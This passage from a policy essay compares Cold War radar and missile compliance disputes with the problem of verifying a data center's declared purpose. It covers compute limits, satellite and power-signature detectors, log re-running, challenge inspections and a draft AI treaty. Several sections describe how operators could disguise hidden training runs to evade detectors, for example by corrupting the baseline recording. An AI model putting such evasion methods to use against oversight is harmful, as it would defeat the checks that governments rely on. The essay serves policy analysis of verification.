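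Postol proposed that Norway and the United States either tear the radar down or promise to switch it off during Russian missile tests. Russia could have checked that promise by listening for the radar's signals. The SA-5 dispute of the 1970s had ended in much the same way. But if the radar was there to watch those tests, switching it off during them would have made it nearly useless. The Russian Defense Ministry did not plan to ask for an inspection. Russia proposed running the radar jointly with Norway, which refused, according to Cole (2000) in *Strategic Weapons*.

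The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and Globus II went into operation in about 2003. By 2017 the United States was paying for another radar on the island, Globus 3, whose official purpose was again to track space debris, according to Drollette (2017) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Russia's Foreign Ministry was still complaining about the site in 2019. The Moscow Times' *Russia Warns It Will Take Measures in Response to Norwegian Spy Radar* (2019) noted that the Norwegian intelligence service had never used the word "Russia" when explaining what its radars were looking for.

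### Why only one of the accused gave way

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile | Globus II radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed test of function | None | A definition of range, with no agreed way to measure it | None |
| Access | One visit, by invitation | A launcher and a canister on display | None |
| Neutral fact-finder | None | None | None |
| Reason to concede | Moscow wanted START | Very little | Very little |

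The accused governments offered access that could not show whether the accusations were true, or offered none. A tour of Vardø would not have helped Russia much either, because visitors would have seen a dish that could track both satellites and warheads. The useful evidence was the record of where the radar had pointed and when, which a military intelligence service was not going to hand over.

A neutral fact-finder would have been most useful in the missile dispute. The question was whether the 9M729 had flown more than 500 kilometers, and someone with both the American tracking data and the Russian test records could probably have answered it. Both governments would have had to trust that person with secrets. At Vardø, a neutral expert might have got no further than Podvig did.

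The Soviet Union gave up an unfinished station to get a treaty it wanted. In early 2019 Washington was offering Russia little except the survival of a treaty that Trump had already said he would leave, and Russia had already fielded several battalions of the missile. Coats thought Russia probably wanted to be free of the treaty's limits, so the threat to end it was weak. In the Vardø dispute, Russia could only offer to accept the defense Washington was planning, which Russia firmly opposed, or threaten to end a treaty that already stood in Washington's way.

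## 2023 to 2026: what shows a data center's purpose, from outside and inside

No treaty limits data centers by their purpose, so a government cannot yet violate one as the Soviet Union violated the ABM Treaty. But researchers have been proposing such rules since 2023, mainly to stop companies and governments from building dangerously powerful AI systems. The closest thing to a rule in force was an American reporting requirement. An executive order of October 2023 told developers to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, until the government rescinded it in January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

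These data centers hold many thousands of specialized chips, and the same chips can do both main kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, as the chips process huge amounts of data. Inference runs a finished model to answer users' requests.

### What "civilian" would mean in a rule

A government could promise that a data center does no military work. That is the everyday meaning of "civilian", and the hardest to check. A model that plans deliveries for a supermarket can plan them for an army, and the chips do the same arithmetic for both, so an inspector would have to find out who the customers are and what they ask for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to check rules on AI, includes military limits among its sample rules. It suggests writing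 them as limits on data, for example on the use of weapons data, and adds that small systems may often be enough for narrow military uses.

A rule could instead forbid training above a fixed number of operations, whether the customer is an army or a university. It would allow military use below that limit. The operator would have to show that the total stayed under the limit, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how. The operator keeps a record of what its chips did, inspectors check the record, and the operator shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

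The strictest version would let a data center only serve models that already exist. Inspectors would not need to add anything up, because any training would be a violation. But they would have to make almost no errors, since modifying an existing model takes much less computing than creating one. They would also have to establish which model was running, because a new model trained elsewhere could use electricity in much the same way as an old one.

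Some proposals combine these ideas. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and let people keep using current models.

### A one-gigawatt campus

Suppose an operator declares that a one-gigawatt campus is for commercial cloud service and inference. A gigawatt is enough power for a city the size of San Diego, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. The declaration is loose because cloud customers rent chips and may train models on them. Under the strictest rule, which would allow no training, the site would be in violation as soon as one customer trained a model. Under a compute limit, the same training could be entirely lawful. A commercial service could also have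 an army as a paying customer.

The campus's capability can be estimated from its power supply. Researchers count chips in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of enforcement proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, so one gigawatt would supply about a million. A new site could probably run more than that. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world's AI chips totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 1.5 million per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the largest site expected in 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, at 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

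Epoch AI puts the peak rate of one H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision. Chips run more slowly on real jobs because they spend time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need about a week for 10²² operations, or about 10¹⁵ a second for each chip, half the peak. At that rate, a campus with a million chips would perform 10²¹ operations a second. Dividing a proposed limit on total operations by this figure gives the time the campus would need to reach the limit.

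| Size of one training run (operations) | Whole campus | A tenth of the campus |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 17 minutes | 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 3 hours | 28 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10²⁷ | 12 days | 116 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten found proposals to ban runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations, and the American reporting rule used 10²⁶. The times in the table are optimistic, since it is hard to keep a million chips working efficiently on one job. Even at a third of the assumed rate, though, the campus would reach the highest limit, 10²⁷, in five weeks.

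Capability therefore doesn't show a data center's purpose, just as it didn't show the Krasnoyarsk radar's. Any campus of this size could break any of the proposed limits, as an honest operator would have to admit. Two of the proposals also cap processing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations a second. The campus's peak speed is 20 to 200 times higher, so such a cap would either forbid all such campuses or need an exception for inference, and applying that exception would again require judging purpose.

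### What satellites and permits show

The rest of the evidence is about what the campus is doing. From weakest to strongest, it consists of satellite images and permits, chip counts, the network layout, electrical measurements, and logs of work that inspectors can re-run. Evidence gathered closer to the chips is stronger, but collecting it exposes more secrets.

Outsiders can establish that the campus exists and roughly how big it is. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find sites through news reports and satellite images, then use commercial imagery, permits and company disclosures to estimate their power and computing capacity. They calculate most chip figures, like the one above, from power rather than by counting chips. Epoch AI had covered 99 sites, with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts including cooling.

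Koopmanschap and Barten describe the best published test of satellite detection, a classifier by Joshua Clymer. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one, because small sites have the same cooling equipment as hospitals or supermarkets. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this one analysis. The example campus is a hundred times the threshold, so its operator could hardly hide it.

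Timing is less exact. Epoch AI tracks construction through filings and new images, which arrive irregularly, so each of its milestones is the earliest date at which a site was expected to reach a given size. Even so, an observer would probably know about the campus long before it was running, which is better than the Americans did at Krasnoyarsk.

Images reveal little about how a data center is used. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that AI sites draw an exceptional amount of power in a small volume, with as many as 72 processors in one cabinet. Heavy cooling on a small building can therefore show that it holds AI chips and is not an ordinary web-hosting center, but it doesn't show whether the chips are used for training or for answering questions.

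A data center's power draw gives a hint of its purpose. Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal (2026), in *From Servers to Sites*, show that chips doing inference switch rapidly between a high-power state while reading a prompt, a lower-power state while writing the answer, and idling. A site that mainly answers people's questions should therefore draw more power when more people are awake, and a steady load around the clock would be a reason to inquire further. But a steady load would prove little, because an operator could legitimately run non-urgent work at night.

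Using this evidence exposes almost none of the operator's secrets, since much of it is already public. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to their main methods.

### Counting chips and limiting the network

Inspectors could visit the campus, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave, as Scher and Thiergart propose. Of the methods in their survey, this one could start immediately. Arms inspectors have counted missiles in much the same way since 1988. A count would replace the estimate of a million chips with a firm number, but it would still show only the campus's capability, not its purpose.

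It would also reveal fairly few secrets. Baker and colleagues consider declaring which chips a company owns much less sensitive than declaring what it does with them. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

A data center's network shows more about its use. In training, chips must constantly exchange the corrections they calculate for the model's weights, while a chip doing inference needs to send out only the finished text. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could use this difference by allowing fast links within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow links between groups, fast enough for inference but too slow for training. They think this could work with small changes to existing equipment and without giving inspectors access to code.

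The limit would divide the example campus into about 7,800 separate groups. At the rate assumed above, one group would need three months for 10²⁴ operations, two and a half years for 10²⁵, and about 250 years for 10²⁷. The limit is much better than evidence of purpose because it removes the ability to do the forbidden work, as the baffles Viktor Karpov offered for the Krasnoyarsk radar were meant to do.

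Researchers keep improving methods of training over slow connections. Scher and Thiergart, like Koopmanschap and Barten, expect this to make limits harder to enforce. A commercial cloud operator could also reasonably refuse, because some customers would want fast links for lawful training runs below the limit. A refusal would therefore not show that the operator was lying.

Fast links throughout a campus are still the closest equivalent to a radar face tilted toward the horizon, because an operator planning only to serve existing models would have little reason to pay for them.

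### Recognizing training by its electricity

About once a second during a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then slow down while they exchange results, so the site's power draw rises and falls at the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm even as it drifts. The detector needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Inspectors could put this meter on a supply cable without entering the computer halls.

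Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and trained a classifier to tell training, inference and non-AI work apart. The most recognizable part of training was the step in which the chip updates the model's weights.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe but recorded the work an operator would declare (inference and idling) and had the detector raise an alarm at anything else. With this method, inspectors don't need examples of forbidden work.

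Rahman and Tajdari used sensors built into the chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities once a second. In all four studies, the researchers also tried disguising training as something else.

| Method | Tested on | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter on the site's supply (Kimpson and colleagues) | Simulated power traces | At least 96% of five-minute periods | 27% of five-minute periods, but 87% of runs within a day | 1% of periods, or 0.1% of day-long runs |
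| Probe with a trained classifier (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 930 recordings from one chip, plus 680 of disguised work | 97% accuracy across the three kinds of work | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule | Counted in the accuracy figure |
| Probe with recordings of declared work (Kimpson) | 23.4 hours from one chip | At least 99.9% of five-second periods | The same, and all 188 hidden episodes in a day's test | One in 8.8 hours |
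| Sensors inside the chips (Rahman and Tajdari) | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy overall | 43–87% | 3.06% |

These results are good for such a new field, but they don't carry over easily to a campus. The site meter's results come from a simulated data center because Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real one. In most of their simulations, one training run accounted for nine-tenths of the site's peak power. A run on a tenth of the example campus would produce a much fainter signal, yet it would reach 10²⁶ operations in 12 days. Equipment and workloads with a similar rhythm, including some kinds of inference, can also cause false alarms.

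The error rates in the single-chip tests would be a problem at a large data center. With a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent, a million chips running only inference would produce about 30,000 false flags each time the classifier ran. One alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 100,000 an hour across the campus. Inspectors would have to look for thousands of chips raising alarms together, as chips in a large run would. That should help if false alarms are scattered, but an unusual customer job that confuses the detector could set off alarms on every chip running it. None of the four studies tested this on a working data center.

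In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, disguising training cut its speed by 28 to 69 percent. In the site-meter study, the most effective disguises needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that a modest meter makes hidden training expensive. That is probably true for a company, but a government with a gigawatt campus might not mind. With that much extra computing, a run of 10²⁷ operations that takes the whole campus 12 days undisguised would take three to six weeks.

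The methods also differ in whom the inspectors must trust. The operator's software reads the sensors inside the chips and could report false values, so Rahman and Tajdari's method needs tamper-resistant hardware. An inspector's own probe avoids this problem, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect it to need physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

Electrical measurements reveal less than a copy of the model would, but they can still reveal details of its design. Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving because it never reads models or data. Yet *Energon* (2025) found that power traces from data-center chips differed visibly with a model's size, including its number of layers. Competitors would want that information, so a company could reasonably object to an outsider's probe on each chip. A meter on the main supply measures all the chips together, so it should reveal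 much less about any one model, although it would still show how busy the site was.

### Logs and re-running the work

The strongest evidence of use would be a complete record of what the campus did and a way to check it. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors must establish that declared work took place as described, that it complied with the rules, that the declared data centers did nothing else, and that there are no hidden ones. At Krasnoyarsk the Americans had found the station, but the Soviet description of it was false.

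To check a description, inspectors would re-run a sample of the declared jobs on computers they trust. If the declared model, code and data are genuine, they should produce the declared results. If one percent of the entries in a log were false, re-running 300 chosen at random would find at least one false entry about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Re-running a job also identifies the model that produced an answer, which no meter can do, so a rule that allowed only existing models would depend on this method.

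Sampling a log cannot reveal work that the operator left out of it. To find omitted work, inspectors must compare the log with what the chips could have done in the same period. Even when the operator is honest, the chips have a lot of unused time. Epoch AI estimates that average power use is 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because of idle chips and maintenance. On the example campus, a fifth of the chips could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about two months, so the operator would have to show that the chips it listed as idle were in fact idle.

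Total energy seems a natural check, since every operation uses some. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden work a perfect meter could miss. The energy E that the meter records is

E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀,

where C₁ and C₂ are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r₁ and r₂ are the average energy each kind uses per operation, and E₀ is overhead such as cooling. The inspector sees only E. The energy per operation is not a fixed property of a chip. It varies with the data, the number format and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. If the declared work could honestly have used anything between a low and a high amount of energy, hidden work can fit in the gap.

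From measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, the meter readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The fraction can exceed one because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule designed to match the expected energy did hide at least 0.41 of capacity. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work under the observed operating conditions, and all other conditions were at their strictest, the figure fell to 0.059.

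If that last fraction held for the example campus, the operator could still hide up to about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations a second. The hidden work would reach 10²⁵ operations in a day and 10²⁷ in just over three months. The best version of this check would therefore be useful for enforcing the highest proposed limit but nearly useless for the lowest. It also assumes that the declared work ran, which only re-running it or a similar check can show.

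Logs detailed enough to re-run a job contain the model's weights, the code and the data, which are nearly everything an AI company wants to keep secret. The data would include customers' requests, which could be state secrets if the campus served an army. A rule against military work would depend most heavily on these records. Baker and colleagues propose two ways to protect them. Both governments could jointly secure a small computing center and let only a short result, such as "compliant", leave it. Or the chips could run an agreed test on encrypted data, using a feature called Confidential Computing. The UK AI Security Institute has tried the second method in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect present versions to be hackable.

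Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research before they could be used, though they thought physical access could often replace the missing technology. Baker and colleagues suggest that whistleblower programs and staff interviews, which need no new devices, could be available much sooner. These methods benefit from the number of people needed to run a campus, since a secret training run would have to be hidden from the engineers who keep the chips working.

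Most of the useful evidence about a data center's purpose would be the accused operator's own secrets, so even an honest operator would have a reason to withhold it. In the radar dispute, by contrast, the accuser had the secrets to protect.

### Why a single visit would show so little

The tilt and direction of the Krasnoyarsk radar were fixed in its buildings, so the Americans could keep measuring them for years before the station worked, and what a photograph showed of them in 1984 was still true in 1988. But an operator can change what a data center does by starting a different program. Kimpson's recordings include hidden training episodes as short as five seconds between periods of ordinary inference.

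A tour of the campus would show the chips, the cooling and perhaps the network cables. If the operator were serving customers that day, visitors could confirm it, but they would not learn how the chips would be used the next day. Monthly inspections would leave enough time between visits for two training runs of 10²⁷ operations. The operator could then move the finished model, which is a set of files, elsewhere before the next visit.

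Monitoring therefore has to be continuous, or at least leave a record that nobody can alter. The first day of monitoring is especially important because Kimpson's method compares the chips with an earlier recording of permitted work. He showed that an operator who managed to run some training during that recording could make the detector miss later training, without raising false alarms that might warn the inspectors. Inspectors could test the detector from time to time by running known training on the chips and checking that the alarm sounded, but in one of his trials the detector passed that test and still missed hidden training.

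The recording would still give both governments a physical description of the declared purpose, made with both sides present before any accusation. The ABM Treaty had no such description for space tracking.

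## 2025 and 2026: who would decide a dispute over a data center's declared purpose

Meters, logs and re-run jobs can show much about what a data center is doing, but an accused government can still dispute what they mean, as the Soviet Union disputed the American measurements of the Krasnoyarsk radar. Someone then has to hear and decide the dispute, and as of December 2026 no body has that job for data centers. Researchers have drafted a treaty, based partly on the rules on chemical weapons, that would create one. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents.

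### What a procedure has to settle

Under the ABM Treaty, either government could bring a question about compliance to the commission, with or without evidence. That was enough for two members, but an agreement with many members would have to settle whether a country like Kenya could complain about a data center in Texas or Guizhou, and on what grounds. A strict standard of evidence would discourage malicious complaints, but it would also exclude accusers who are right but can't reveal how they know. Governments have partly solved this problem at the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, by giving its staff intelligence in confidence.

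Someone also has to establish the facts. In the Krasnoyarsk dispute, each government gathered its own evidence, mostly by satellite. At a data center, an accuser would need either inspectors or the operator's cooperation.

Nobody judged the radar dispute, so neither side formally bore the burden of proof, though in practice Moscow benefited from the doubt. The burden matters more for data centers because the detectors make mistakes. The site meter that Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. If inspectors used it to test an honest campus every day, there would be about a 31 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵). If an operator hid a run on one day in a thousand and the meter caught 87 percent of them, slightly more than half of all the alarms would be false. An alarm would therefore be a good reason to inspect the inside of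 a campus, but weak grounds for a penalty.

Soviet crews kept working on the radar for four years while the two commissioners exchanged statements. An automatic halt would have prevented this, but halting a data center is expensive. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so the million chips on the example one-gigawatt campus would cost about $31 billion. If the chips last four years, each idle month wastes about $650 million of their value, and a rival could cause that loss just by complaining. Slowing the links between groups of chips during an investigation would be cheaper, because the operator could keep answering users' requests.

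The Krasnoyarsk dispute could not end without Soviet consent. Under other procedures, governments would vote, a court or arbitrator would decide, or each government would decide for itself.

The ABM Treaty also named no penalty. Demolishing the Krasnoyarsk radar was a satisfactory remedy because the radar itself was the violation. After a forbidden training run, inspectors could never be sure they had destroyed every copy of the model. Penalties for data centers would therefore have to work mainly by deterring violations or by taking away the chips needed for the next run.

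### Inspectors who report to a voting council

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, is the most developed example of this model. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, and a council of 41 member governments votes on what to do about their findings.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government that suspects another can ask it for an explanation directly or through the council. If doubt remains after 60 days, the accuser can request a special session of all the members. It can also skip these steps and request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any place in the accused country, declared or not.

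The accused government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival, and they may then stay for 84 hours unless both sides agree to more. The council can stop the inspection only in the first 12 hours, and only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) find the request frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope. The accuser and the accused have no vote on this. Afterwards the council considers whether there was a violation and whether the accuser abused its right. If the accuser did, it may have to pay some of the cost.

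These limits were written for chemical plants, where traces of a substance can remain for weeks. The 12 hours and 108 hours add up to five days, in which the example campus could finish four training runs of 10²⁶ operations and delete the records. The convention also lets the host protect its secrets by removing papers, covering equipment and logging off its computers. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still take samples after that, but at a data center they would be there to inspect the computers.

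In the convention's first 24 years no government requested a challenge inspection, and there is no sign that any has done so since. The OPCW completed a trial challenge inspection in the United States in August 2001. By June 2014 its inspectors had carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries, according to the American Chemical Society, which describes the routine ones as cooperative visits to check what governments had declared.

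An accuser has reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim innocence, even if it moved the evidence before they got in, and it can request an inspection of the accuser in return. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never requested an inspection.

A week after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma on April 7, 2018, the United States and its allies bombed sites in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argued that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and questioned the choice of one of the targets. The legal argument is sound, but the article had no example to cite of the procedure working.

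The OPCW has had more success with investigations of alleged attacks, which it can launch in under 24 hours, according to the International Peace Institute (2017). In 2020 its investigators found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in late March 2017. This was the first time its staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, four years after the attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, caused part of the delay by using its UN Security Council veto in 2017 to end an earlier joint inquiry. OPCW members then voted to set up their own team, which was possible because no government has a veto there.

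### Courts, and governments that judge for themselves

A court or an arbitrator would be best at settling disputes over wording. Judges could have ruled on the American radar at Thule, for example, and they could decide whether adapting an existing model for a customer counts as training. They would still depend on inspectors for the facts.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, would also be hard to bring to court or hold to a ruling. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both governments have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the mid-1980s, during a case brought by Nicaragua. Nicaragua won, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the ruling. China refused to take part in an arbitration over the South China Sea and rejected the ruling against it in 2016. Either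 country could promise in a new treaty to obey rulings about data centers, but an accuser would be unwise to rely on that promise.

Where there is no common judge, each government decides for itself. In the Krasnoyarsk dispute, the United States only refused to conclude new arms agreements, but in August 1998 it destroyed the Al-Shifa factory in Khartoum with cruise missiles. Washington said the plant was linked to chemical weapons. Sudan said it made medicines and asked the UN to send investigators, which the United States opposed. Outsiders have disputed the American evidence ever since.

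*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a policy that depends on governments judging one another's data centers for themselves. The authors expect rival powers to deter one another from racing for dominance in AI by threatening sabotage, beginning with cyberattacks and extending if necessary to strikes on data centers. This requires no inspectors or votes. But each government would have to understand the other's data centers correctly from outside, where training and inference can look much alike, and a mistake could lead to an attack on a data center that was being used as declared.

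### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. They have written the most detailed draft treaty, although they treat its numbers as guesses.

The limits on training depend on the amount of computing, not the model's purpose. Under Article II, training that exceeds these limits without authorization "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An operator that exceeded the limit could not defend itself by saying the model was for weather forecasting. It would have needed permission in advance, which the draft's technical body could give for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars. Under the ABM Treaty, by contrast, a government could build a large radar first and explain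 its purpose when someone objected.

The limits do not forbid an army from using existing models. Under this draft, a complaint that a "commercial" campus was secretly doing military work would therefore fail unless the campus was also training models. This makes the rule easier to enforce, but it does not help a government worried about military use.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Governments would update their lists every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The example campus could stay where it was, in private hands, but it would have to accept continuous monitoring, at first with inspectors on site. For a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the operator would submit its code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors in the building would both have to approve the run in writing.

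Article VII has the toughest rule. If the technical body judges that it cannot be sure enough that chips are not doing forbidden work, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors must check that they stay off. The burden of proof is on the operator, so the rule would apply even without evidence of a violation. Most ways of checking chips were not ready when Scher and Thiergart surveyed them in 2024, so under a strict reading many data centers might have to switch off their chips at first. Scher and colleagues accept something like this, writing that until the technology matures, chips would have to be either continuously monitored on site or switched off.

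The technical body would answer to an executive council with two initial members, the United States and China. The council would appoint its director, approve challenge inspections and act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency the director could tighten a limit alone for up to 30 days.

The draft keeps the main weakness of the 1972 commission. Read by itself, Article III would let China veto an order from the technical body to switch off a Chinese campus, and would let either power block a challenge inspection on its own soil. The veto would prevent an official finding, but it would not hide much, because inspectors would already be at the declared sites and the United States and China would go on checking each other independently.

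The draft also commits the parties to a dispute-resolution process meant to prevent unnecessary "Protective Actions" against a suspected violator. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disabling chips. If a veto blocked everything else, each government would again judge for itself, though with far better information than Washington had in 1983.

| Choice | ABM Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft of November 2025 |
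|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Either government | Any member | Inspectors on site, or any member |
| Who finds the facts | Each side, from outside | OPCW inspectors | A technical body, plus separate American and Chinese checks |
| Burden of proof | Not stated | The accused must make every reasonable effort to show compliance | On the operator |
| Work during a dispute | Continues | Continues | Stops if inspectors cannot verify it |
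| Who decides | Both governments, by agreement | A council of 41, usually by two-thirds | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| After a finding | No penalty named | Loss of rights, referral to the UN | Sanctions, up to disabling chips |

### Objections

The United States and China would have to agree first, and both are wary of outside limits. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In November 2026 President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Most of his supporters would see an international official with the authority to shut down a data center in Texas as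 that kind of regulation. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because the sites a government most wants to protect may be the ones others most want to see. The draft would give inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as those of armies and intelligence agencies, in exchange for more automatic monitoring. Scher and colleagues admit that members might find this unfair. The arrangement also recreates the problem of Agreed Statement F, since a government could change how closely inspectors looked at a campus by labeling it "sensitive". Baker and colleagues propose a small, jointly guarded computing center, which would handle secrecy better. It could replace the inspector's visit but not the council, because governments would still have to decide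 what to do when the result was "not compliant".

Malicious complaints are a smaller problem than they first appear. The Chemical Weapons Convention has safeguards against them, and so far the difficulty has been getting anyone to complain at all. Permanent inspectors would also reduce the need for formal accusations, since they could ask about a strange power reading the same afternoon. Switching off chips because of a complaint alone would be dangerous, but the draft's rule depends on the technical body's judgment.

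The most serious objection to this draft concerns the strongest states. Other countries would have to accept inspections and depend on approved sales for new chips, while the United States and China held the vetoes. Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, could not easily join as a state, so the draft suggests a separate arrangement like the one under which it already accepts nuclear inspections. The draft defends the two-member council on the grounds that it reflects where power in AI lies and can act quickly, and it allows for adding members. It is probably right that no agreement would work without both countries, but a smaller country would have little reason to expect the council ever to find against an American or a Chinese campus.

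### What exists in December 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss AI risks, but the Chinese delegation treated the worry about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to American export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times. That November the two governments agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

The two governments went further in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese government called them an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. Both governments promised another exchange, the Americans "by November" and the Chinese "in November".

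Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the United States and China expected to compare methods of testing models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He thought each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting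 each other.

The channel is meant to warn of accidents, though a government could conceivably use it to ask about a suspicious campus. Nothing published requires the other side to answer an accusation or let anyone in. Even the Standing Consultative Commission had regular sessions and written rules. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

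The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain always under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks, and that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. This is the closest the two have come to a rule about military AI, but it would not help settle a dispute over a campus's declared purpose, because an army could keep a human in every decision and still run its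 models in a building declared as commercial.

Neither government appears to have announced a formal session of the dialogue by the end of November. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. According to TechRadar, the new rules target Chinese organizations that rent computing in data centers abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The United States is already deciding for itself who may use data centers in other countries, and China has no common body to appeal to.

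The European Commission has stronger powers, but they apply to companies. Under the EU's AI Act it can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose AI model, test the model, order the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fined company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. The law also presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk and leaves the provider to argue otherwise, which is a sensible precedent for deciding who bears the burden of proof. But the Commission's case would concern a model offered in Europe. The law does not cover AI systems used only for military or national security purposes, and it does not let the Commission judge one government's complaint about another's data center.

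The White House accord of September 29, 2026, signed by Trump and six technology companies, is weaker still. It promises internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. An auditor might well learn what a company's campus was being used for, but the accord gives foreign governments no place to bring a complaint.

### The campus before a two-party commission

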